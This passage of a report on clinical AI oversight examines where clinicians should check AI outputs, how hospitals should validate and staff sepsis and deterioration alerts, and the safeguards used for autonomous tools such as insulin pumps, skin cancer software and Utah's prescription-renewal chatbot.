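Rajpurkar has also suggested showing the AI's answer only when it is likely to help. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026) report in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that errors fell by 10 percentage points when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident. But a clinician who is confident and wrong never sees the correction, and the German safety net exists to catch that case. A hospital could combine the two approaches by hiding the AI's answer from confident clinicians unless it strongly contradicts them.

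The Swedish protocol already does some of this. It showed marks on fewer than a quarter of scans and used the score mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each one. That may partly explain why it worked better than simply displaying a probability, although the software, the task and the radiologists also differed.

### A rule for placing the check

A check is worth its time if it catches enough serious errors. If one output in 200 contains a serious error and clinicians catch 60% of them, they catch one error in about every 333 checks. At two minutes per check, catching one error takes about 11 hours. Most people would accept 11 hours of work to prevent a missed brain bleed, but not to correct a wrong room number in an appointment letter. The hospital should also subtract from the check's benefit any harm caused when clinicians reject correct outputs.

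Four questions then help to decide where the check goes:

1. **Time pressure:** Could waiting for a clinician harm the patient? If so, let the AI's output start a step that staff can easily reverse, and check it straight afterwards.
2. **Ease of checking:** Can a clinician confirm the output in seconds from what is on the screen? If so, the AI can go first. If checking means doing the whole task again, the clinician should do it before seeing the AI's answer.
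3. **Cost of an error:** Could a single missed error kill or disable someone? If so, add a second check that is likely to fail for different reasons.
4. **Volume:** Do the hours fit the rota? If not, sort the cases by risk and reduce checking where local results show that it is safe. If they don't show that, produce fewer outputs or don't use the system.

No trial has tested these questions as a set, but they lead to quite different protocols for three common outputs.

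The product in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) can mark suspected bleeding on a head CT while the radiologist reads it, and can also help to prioritise scans. Because minutes matter and staff can easily reorder the reading list, a flag should move a scan up the list without anyone's approval. The protocol also needs a maximum wait for every emergency scan, perhaps an hour, to protect patients whose bleeds the software misses.

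A radiologist should record her own answer before opening the AI's marks, because she can dismiss a false mark at a glance but can find a missing one only by reading the whole scan. If comparing her answer with the marks takes 20 seconds per scan, 600 scans a month take 3 hours and 20 minutes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs and found that radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The negative results may have been right more often, but a radiologist is also less likely to challenge a false negative if she sees it before reading the scan herself.

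Suggested doses of tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted organ, are fewer and harder to verify. Too little risks rejection and too much can damage the kidneys. Ramesh and colleagues report that a Mayo Clinic tool was 70–80% accurate in its first simulated tests with 15 clinicians. At that rate, six to nine suggestions a day would be wrong on a service with 30 patients. The next dose is usually hours away, so the prescriber has time to enter her own dose before seeing the software's. The software should calculate its dose without using hers. If the two differ by more than 20%, a pharmacist checks the blood results and decides before the next dose. Ten such cases a day, at five minutes each, take 50 minutes. The prescriber and the software may still agree on a wrong dose, so the protocol should also set the date of the next blood test.

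AI-drafted replies to patients' messages are numerous and rarely urgent, and most errors in them do little harm. For questions about parking or appointment times, the AI can draft first and a receptionist can approve the reply. For questions about symptoms, medicines or test results, a clinician should read the patient's message and the relevant part of the record before opening the draft, because they can't tell from a fluent reply what it leaves out. Staff would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to handle 200 messages a day, at 20 seconds for each of 120 administrative messages and 90 seconds for each of 80 clinical ones.

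The software can also mislabel messages. It may, for example, treat a message as a scheduling request when a patient asks to move Thursday's appointment because her chest pain is back. Receptionists therefore need a standing instruction to pass on any message that mentions a symptom, whatever its label, and a clinician has to be available to take it. If checking a draft properly takes longer than writing the reply, the clinic should switch off drafting for that kind of message.

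## Local testing and response rules for patient deterioration alerts

Patient deterioration software uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic record to recalculate each patient's risk every few minutes or every hour, and alerts staff when the risk crosses a threshold. Some systems predict any serious decline, such as an unplanned move to intensive care. Others look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs and is easier to treat early. An alert sends someone to a patient nobody had planned to see, whereas radiologists read mammograms whether or not software scores them first. A hospital needs to find out how well the alert works on its own patients and make sure that someone is free to respond.

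### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case for local testing is a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic, whose electronic record system many American hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

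The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across external tests of the same model, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Some of the model's apparent skill came from data that reflected doctors' own suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time using only data from before they met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% of the time using only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a culture already suspects an infection, so she learns little from an alert that follows the order.

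In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version in live use on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

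| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria met | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and it still performed well on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. But the same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14.

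Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time (last row of the table). Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Emergency staff may well have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without the alert, but a hospital should know that the alert doesn't cover them.

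The study also counted patients as septic only if they received cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore be counted as correct even if the patient doesn't have sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the launch, which suggests this effect was small. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the alerts improved patient outcomes.

### Past records, silent running and a limited launch

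Local validation of an alert has three stages. First, the hospital runs the model on a year or two of past records and compares its scores with what happened to each patient. The test must use only data that would have been available to the software at the time. If a nurse took blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reported the result at 9:30, the 9:00 score can't include that result. The hospital should also repeat the analysis without any scores from after a doctor ordered cultures or antibiotics, because the first Epic model did worst when those scores were excluded. It can then choose a provisional threshold.

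Next, the hospital runs the system on live patients without showing the results to staff. This silent test finds faults that do not show up in old records, such as a laboratory feed that arrives two hours late. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-month silent test of the sepsis system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay. They set the threshold partly by workload, judging that one nurse should handle at most four high-risk alerts an hour.

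Duke also told the reviewers to contact the patient's team if they saw someone who needed immediate action. Every silent test needs a rule like this, because without one a reviewer may see a patient deteriorating and not alert the team, to avoid interfering with the test.

The silent stage is also the best time to measure accuracy, because the alerts aren't yet changing anyone's treatment. After launch, if a nurse responds to a correct alert and prevents the patient's decline, the alert will look false in the records. A hospital replacing an older alert can't measure accuracy this cleanly unless it switches the old one off. The four systems in Wong and colleagues' study relied on their older alerts for patient care.

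A limited launch then tests how staff respond. Duke began in one emergency department in November 2018 and added two community hospitals the following June. Early on, messages passed through a charge nurse didn't reliably reach the bedside nurse, so callers began phoning that nurse directly. A hospital should decide beforehand which results would stop the launch, such as fewer than one alert in ten being correct or staff reaching fewer than 80% of patients on time. Its legal duty to monitor a high-risk system applies as soon as the first ward goes live.

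### What a small test can prove

Dennstädt and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that tested its system on 100 past cases. If the system is right in 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, which may be precise enough for an overall figure. But if ten of the patients are over 85 and the system is right about nine of them, the interval for that group runs from about 60% to 98%, which is too wide to show whether the system works well or badly for them.

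Overall accuracy is a poor measure when deterioration is rare. If 2% of patients deteriorate, software that never raises an alert is right 98% of the time. The hospital needs to know the software's sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients it flags) and specificity (the share of other patients it does not flag).

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients in the test deteriorate, not on the total number tested. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a test of 500 would include about ten who do. If the system catches six of those ten, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 92 deteriorating patients, or 4,600 patients in all. It can get that many quickly from past records, but a silent test in a hospital with 500 new patients a week would take about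 nine weeks. Measuring sensitivity equally well in a subgroup would require about 92 deteriorating patients from that subgroup, so a small hospital may need to pool records with neighbouring hospitals.

The positive predictive value is quicker to estimate because staff need to review only the alerts. If half of 50 reviewed alerts are correct, the true share is probably between 37% and 63%. To find the patients the system missed, the review should also include every ward death and unplanned transfer to intensive care that happened without an alert.

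### How much work the alerts create

Suppose a hospital has 500 ward patients on a given day and 2%, or ten, are deteriorating. An alert system with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches six of the ten and also flags about 24 of the other 490. Staff therefore receive about 30 alerts, six of them correct. If a nurse spends 15 minutes on each, they take over seven hours in total.

These figures are realistic. In the test at MetroHealth, 1.8% of visits involved sepsis, and a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96% gave a positive predictive value of 20%, though this was calculated per hospital visit rather than per day.

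Lowering the threshold finds more of the deteriorating patients but adds false alerts much faster. The figures for the lower and higher thresholds are also illustrative:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts | Correct alerts | Patients missed | Nurse hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 98% | 14 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 60% | 95% | 30 | 6 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Low | 80% | 85% | 82 | 8 | 2 | 20.4 |

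Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds two more patients and takes about four extra hours of work. Lowering it from middle to low also finds two more, but takes almost 13 extra hours. That might still be worthwhile if there are enough nurses. If there aren't, those on duty will rush through all 82 alerts and may miss patients they would have found if there were only 30.

The calculation allows one alert per patient, but a patient's score can stay above the threshold for hours, and the second Epic model recalculates it every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score separately, only one in 21 to 35 came in the 12 hours before sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier whether its positive predictive value counts patients or alerts.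 It should also match staffing to admissions, because alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, uses a model called Advance Alert Monitor in its 21 Northern California hospitals. Every hour, the model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports a sensitivity of 49% and one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about 14 a day for 500 patients.

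Two pilot hospitals showed the scores to ward clinicians every six hours. Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff at the other 19 to avoid alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts when there are too many. Trained nurses now watch a dashboard remotely for all the hospitals, day and night. When an alert appears, one of them reads the patient's chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange an urgent palliative care consultation.

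The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and record what happened. The record uses a standard phrase, which makes compliance easy to count. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports compliance consistently above 90%. The remote nurse can see in the chart if the assessment hasn't happened, and follow up.

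Rapid response nurses have no regular patients. Kaiser assigned 4.2 full-time posts per hospital to the role, just enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times if nobody is on leave or sick.

The programme launched in stages at the 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019, so Escobar compared patients who triggered an alert at a hospital with the programme to patients whose scores would have triggered one at a hospital that hadn't started yet. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the patients in the programme died, compared with 20.4% of the others. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), or about three deaths avoided for every 1,000 ward patients.

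Hospitals mostly started in an order that suited the implementation teams, so this wasn't a randomised trial. Mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold, which is some evidence against a general improvement in care. But Escobar found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and couldn't rule out a broad change in hospital culture.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

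Duke built Sepsis Watch for its emergency department after earlier alerts had tired staff without improving outcomes. Each hour, the model estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Separate software checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. On an average day during the silent test, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk.

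A rapid response nurse sees these patients on a tablet, reads their charts and phones the senior emergency doctor about each one. Treatment starts only if the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely. The nurse then tracks whether staff complete the recommended tests and treatments by the three-hour and six-hour deadlines, and follows up on any that are late.

The phone call from nurse to doctor was the weak point. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. One nurse described waiting an hour or two to reach a doctor busy with other patients. Another said it would be hard to press doctors who didn't know her. One doctor complained that every call interrupted the work, and another had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. Naming a second doctor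 to phone after 10 or 15 minutes would have spared the nurses much of the waiting and the need to press the first doctor.

Before the system launched, 50.9% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped to build the system, says that Duke's three-hour compliance with the federal sepsis measure has doubled since then. This is a before-and-after comparison, and higher compliance may not mean that more patients survive. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed studies of the measure and found limited evidence that it reduces deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests*.

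Few hospitals could copy the whole project. Sendak and colleagues estimate that it took about 8,000 hours of staff time, excluding the work of students and trainees.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, sends its sepsis alerts to the clinicians treating the patient, with no remote nurse in between. Each alert stays pending until a clinician reviews it and records whether they think the patient has sepsis. A doctor or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, evaluated 89% of alerts in five hospitals over two years. Alerts sent directly to busy clinicians can work, but a hospital copying this design still needs a rule for the other 11%.

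The main study of patient outcomes covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Every patient had an alert, so the result concerns response speed and doesn't measure the effect of the alert itself.

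Even the effect of responding quickly to alerts is uncertain. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an overwhelmed team may leave alerts pending and also give worse care. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, replied that such factors had little influence on how clinicians responded, and that earlier research also links fast treatment to survival. His reply is reasonable, but textbook cases of sepsis may be easier to confirm and to treat, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference.

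### Is it the algorithm or the nurses?

A hospital that buys Kaiser's model without its nurses would be buying only part of what Escobar tested. The programme combined a score, remote nurses, a rapid response nurse with no other patients, a three-hour limit and better access to palliative care. An invented example, with deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, shows why the study can't divide the credit:

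| | Usual staffing | Extra nurses and a response rule |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 200 | 180 |
| Algorithm | 195 | 168 |

A study like Kaiser's compares the 200 deaths with the 168 but doesn't show how many deaths would occur with the algorithm alone or the nurses alone. In this example, the algorithm alone prevents five deaths and the nurses alone prevent 20, but a hospital that saw only the total of 32 might give the software most of the credit.

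Two other studies, both cited by Escobar, give a rough idea of the missing figures. In a study by Bedoya and colleagues, ward nurses largely ignored an automated warning score, which changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, alerts shortened hospital stays but also changed neither of those outcomes.

A simple alarm with a good response may do better. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a British hospital that automatically sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team, without using a complex prediction model. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study compared one period with another, so other changes may explain the drop.

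Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes the clearest test of an alert from Epic's model, a randomised quality improvement study in MetroHealth's emergency department. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022 that patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the alert, and 3.0 hours when they didn't. The study used the first Epic model, which had performed badly in Michigan. Both groups were in the same department at the same time, so the difference is easier to attribute to the alert. But the alert also brought in a pharmacist, which may have been what made it useful.

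Recent studies haven't settled whether digital alerts reduce deaths. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) examined four English trusts. Mortality among patients with serious infections fell in all four after digital screening began, but only one trust had a significant fall linked to the alerts once the analysis adjusted for existing trends and the mix of patients. Staff reported that alerts worked better where an emergency outreach team was available day and night.

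*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reported a more striking result for Epic's model in a single health system. In the four months after clinicians could see the scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected. Other changes in care or in the patients probably explain much of this one-third reduction in deaths from all causes. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for about 46% of hospital deaths. If the share was similar in this health system, the score would have had to prevent nearly three-quarters of sepsis deaths to account for the whole difference.

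A result from San Diego is more plausible but has a similar weakness. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* found that the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced an alert for nurses. It compared 705 days before the launch with only 145 days after it.

A comparison group helps rule out changes that affected the whole hospital. Verma and colleagues compared general medicine wards that introduced an alert called CHARTwatch with specialist wards that didn't, in a Canadian study included in the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. But the alert came with a new care pathway for high-risk patients, so even with a comparison group, the study couldn't separate the effect of the alert from that of the pathway.

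A response nurse needs some way of choosing whom to see, since spending 15 minutes a day with each of 500 patients would take 125 hours. A manual early warning score might be good enough for this without the algorithm, and it costs far less than a new model. A hospital could test this by first giving every ward the response nurse and the time limit, then switching on the algorithm ward by ward in random order. Most hospitals already introduce alerts in stages, so randomizing the order would add little cost.

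Until more hospitals do this, the safest reading of the evidence is that staffing and response rules matter at least as much as the choice of model. A hospital that can afford only one should probably hire a night response nurse rather than buy a better model.

### A sample alert protocol

The time limits should be based on the warning time measured in the silent test. Kaiser's three-hour limit suits a model that predicts 12 hours ahead. At Emory, half of the correct alerts came less than 1.9 hours before patients met the sepsis criteria, so a three-hour limit would often have been too long.

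The sample protocol below is for the 500-patient hospital with 30 alerts a day and assumes a median warning of four hours. It requires one response nurse on duty at all times. If the nurse refers half of the alerts to a doctor and each referral takes 20 minutes, the referrals add five hours of doctors' work a day. All the limits are illustrative, and no trial has tested this exact protocol.

**Deterioration alert: adult wards**

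| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The patient's score reaches the threshold set in local testing. Patients receiving comfort care only are excluded. The software silences repeat alerts for eight hours, unless the score rises into the highest band. |
| Responder | The response nurse on duty, who has no other patients. The outreach nurse is the deputy. |
| Time limit for the nurse | Open the alert within 10 minutes. See the patient within 30 minutes of the alert, take a full set of observations, including breathing rate, and ask the ward nurse about any concerns. |
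| Decision | Call the ward doctor, or close the alert with a reason. If the observations meet the hospital's emergency criteria, call the emergency team at once. |
| Time limit for the doctor | Answer the call within 10 minutes. See the patient within 60 minutes of the alert and record a plan. |
| Escalation | Alert unopened at 10 minutes: the software pages the deputy. Ward doctor doesn't answer within 10 minutes: the nurse calls the registrar. No doctor at the bedside by 60 minutes: the nurse calls the consultant on call. Nobody needs permission to escalate. |
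| Override reason | Choose one: cause known and already treated; incorrect data; usual for this patient; care plan rules out escalation; other, with a short explanation. The ward nurse repeats the observations within two hours of any override, unless the care plan says otherwise. |
| Record | The software stores the score and the times of the alert, opening and closure. The nurse and doctor record their arrival times, findings and decisions under a standard heading in the patient's notes. |
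| Patients without an alert | Ordinary observation rounds and emergency calling criteria still apply, because the system misses about four in ten deteriorating patients. |
| System failure | If scores stop for 30 minutes or alerts reach five times the usual rate, the site manager suspends the system and tells every ward to use the manual warning score. |

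## AI that acts without a clinician reviewing each case

Some medical AI acts by itself, unlike a deterioration alert, which does nothing for a patient until somebody responds to it. An insulin pump changes the dose while its owner sleeps, skin cancer software can discharge a patient, and Utah is testing a chatbot that renews prescriptions.

People can still oversee such systems by limiting the cases they handle, making them hand difficult cases to a person, reviewing some of their decisions afterwards, and suspending them. None of these fully replaces a clinician's check. Handover works only if the system detects that a case is difficult, and a later review may find an error only after the patient has taken the wrong drug for a month.

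| | Insulin pump | Skin cancer software | Utah's prescription chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Background insulin, up to a maximum dose | Lesions that a camera can capture clearly | Renewals of about 190 listed drugs |
| Handover | Returns to a preset rate and sounds an alarm if the sensor fails | Refers anything not clearly harmless to a dermatologist | Passes complex or contradictory cases to a doctor |
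| Later review | The clinic reads the data about every three months | The hospital checks cleared patients against later cancer diagnoses | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals a month in the final phase |
| Suspension | The patient switches to manual control | The clinical owner returns all cases to dermatologists | The state can end the agreement at any time |

### What the law permits

The AI Act allows AI to act without a clinician reviewing each case, because Article 14 requires proportionate oversight rather than a check of every output. But the provider must have designed and certified the product for use without review. Otherwise, a department that stops reading the scans the software clears violates Article 26.

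The General Data Protection Regulation is stricter. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When such a decision uses health data, the hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that permits it. It is debatable whether clearing a mole counts as such a decision, so asking for consent and offering a human review is safer. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept the restriction for health data.

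X-rays also come under radiation law. EU rules make a practitioner responsible for every medical exposure, including the evaluation of the result, and British regulations require a recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure. A hospital should therefore consult its radiation regulator before it lets software issue the only report. Photographing a mole involves no ionising radiation, which may partly explain why autonomous AI reached NHS dermatology first.

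Since 2018, the US FDA has authorised diagnostic software that works alone, beginning with a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Prescribing is harder to automate because state and federal laws reserve it for licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Utah waived its own rules for the chatbot but can't waive federal law, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

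### The patient as overseer

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the pump to keep the level in range. Some of these programs use fixed formulas and may not count as AI under the Act, but they raise the same oversight problem. EU device law puts such closed-loop systems in class III, its highest-risk class.

The evidence for the pumps is good. In a trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either an automated system or a sensor with an ordinary pump for six months. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

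Clinicians can't approve every insulin dose a pump gives, but a clinic with 300 pump users can review each patient's data four times a year. At 20 minutes a review, that takes 400 hours a year. If a review shows that a patient's glucose drops every night at 3 a.m., the clinic can change the pump's settings, though reviews happen too late to stop a bad dose.

The patient oversees the program in real time. She is well placed to do this because she knows when she has just eaten or is about to go running, and she sees the effect of a wrong dose within hours. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can take over safely only with enough awareness of the situation. The 2019 trial had one case of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It happened in the automated group after the part that delivers insulin under the skin failed. When that part fails, the program can keep ordering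 insulin that never arrives, so the patient needs a rule for responding, such as testing for ketones and replacing the part if glucose stays high for two hours.

A hospital needs its own rule for when a patient can't oversee their insulin pump. If a pump user arrives confused or is about to have an anaesthetic, the admitting nurse should call the diabetes team, and a named clinician should decide immediately whether the pump stays on and who monitors it.

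### Clearing images alone

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification in 2022 for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The software reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with very high confidence. Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial tool for this task on X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients in 2023. The tool missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays and one of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had missed 6.5% of the critical ones.

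That result is strong on safety, but the tool would reduce workload only slightly because it correctly cleared just 120 X-rays, or 7.8% of the total. It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong, although nearly all of those errors were minor. A clinic where most X-rays are normal would save more time and see a smaller share of wrong reports.

DERM, skin cancer software from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions. In 2025 it obtained a class III certificate in Europe for use without a clinician's review. The same year NICE, which assesses technologies for the NHS, recommended it for three years of conditional use while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

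The hospital should ask what share of cancers such software misses. Suppliers often quote the share of cleared patients who are free of cancer, but that figure would be high even if the software cleared patients at random, because most people referred don't have cancer. Suppose 1,000 people are referred and 60 have cancer. If the software catches 58 of the cancers and clears 376 of the 940 patients without cancer, it misses two of the 60 cancers, and about 99.5% of the patients it clears are free of cancer. If it cleared the same number at random, about 94% of them would be free of cancer.

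Random sampling is a poor way to find those two patients. A 5% sample of the cleared group would contain 19 people and would miss both patients nine times out of ten. It makes more sense to have dermatologists reread the cases that the software narrowly cleared, match all cleared patients to later cancer diagnoses, and tell each patient which changes mean they should come back.

### Utah's prescription pilot

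Doctronic's chatbot can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle. The chatbot checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

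Early accounts, including Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, said physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement requires much less review, with a first batch of 250 patients in total. It lists nine drug classes, so the reported version would have required 2,250 reviews.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
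|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The pilot started in January 2026 and was still in phase one seven months later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommendations. The chatbot escalated the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and physicians considered about a third of these escalations overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare also reports that phase two will check only 10% of cases, which contradicts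 the agreement. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the 10% figure may be an amendment or a mistake.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most.

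### What 250 clean cases prove

If a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 serious errors a month at 10,000 monthly renewals. If all 1,250 cases in the first two phases are free of serious errors, the limit falls to 0.24%, or 24 a month.

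For Doctronic, the 1.2% limit is too optimistic. Wrong approvals are the dangerous mistakes, because a doctor sees the cases that the chatbot declines. If the chatbot approves 72% of 250 requests, reviewers have only 180 approvals to check, and the limit rises to 1.7%. If they also notice only 60% of serious errors, it rises to 2.8%. They may notice fewer, because they judge each case on the information the chatbot gathered. For example, if the chatbot never asked a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, the reviewer has no reason to object to the approval.

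The average can also hide a high error rate among the riskiest drugs. The list includes vitamins and eye drops, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots and can cause serious bleeding. If ten of the 250 patients take such drugs and all ten renewals are sound, the true error rate for that group could still be about 26%. A separate batch of 250 for each drug class would have greatly reduced this problem.

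The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the chatbot, but it sets no pass mark. For a similar pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail that test. But agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, because Legion could pass with nine disagreements in the second batch even if all nine were dangerous errors by the AI.

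Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates. That may well be sensible, but the tuned system would approve harder cases than the ones physicians had reviewed, so the count of reviewed cases should restart from zero.

### The dispute over the doctor's review

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a renewal request can lead a doctor to notice that a disease is getting worse.

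In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the objection to phase one but not to phase three, the phase that worried the board. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

Supporters compare the chatbot with ordinary care, not with an ideal doctor. Doctronic argues in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) points out that people who run out of medicine get sicker. A patient who waits three weeks for a signature on her blood pressure tablets is also at risk, but no error log records that risk. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the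 same comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). To consider whether the chatbot should need access to patients' health records, it looked at what information doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison still lacks a figure for how often doctors renew wrongly, and without one nobody can say whether 1% is better or worse than usual.

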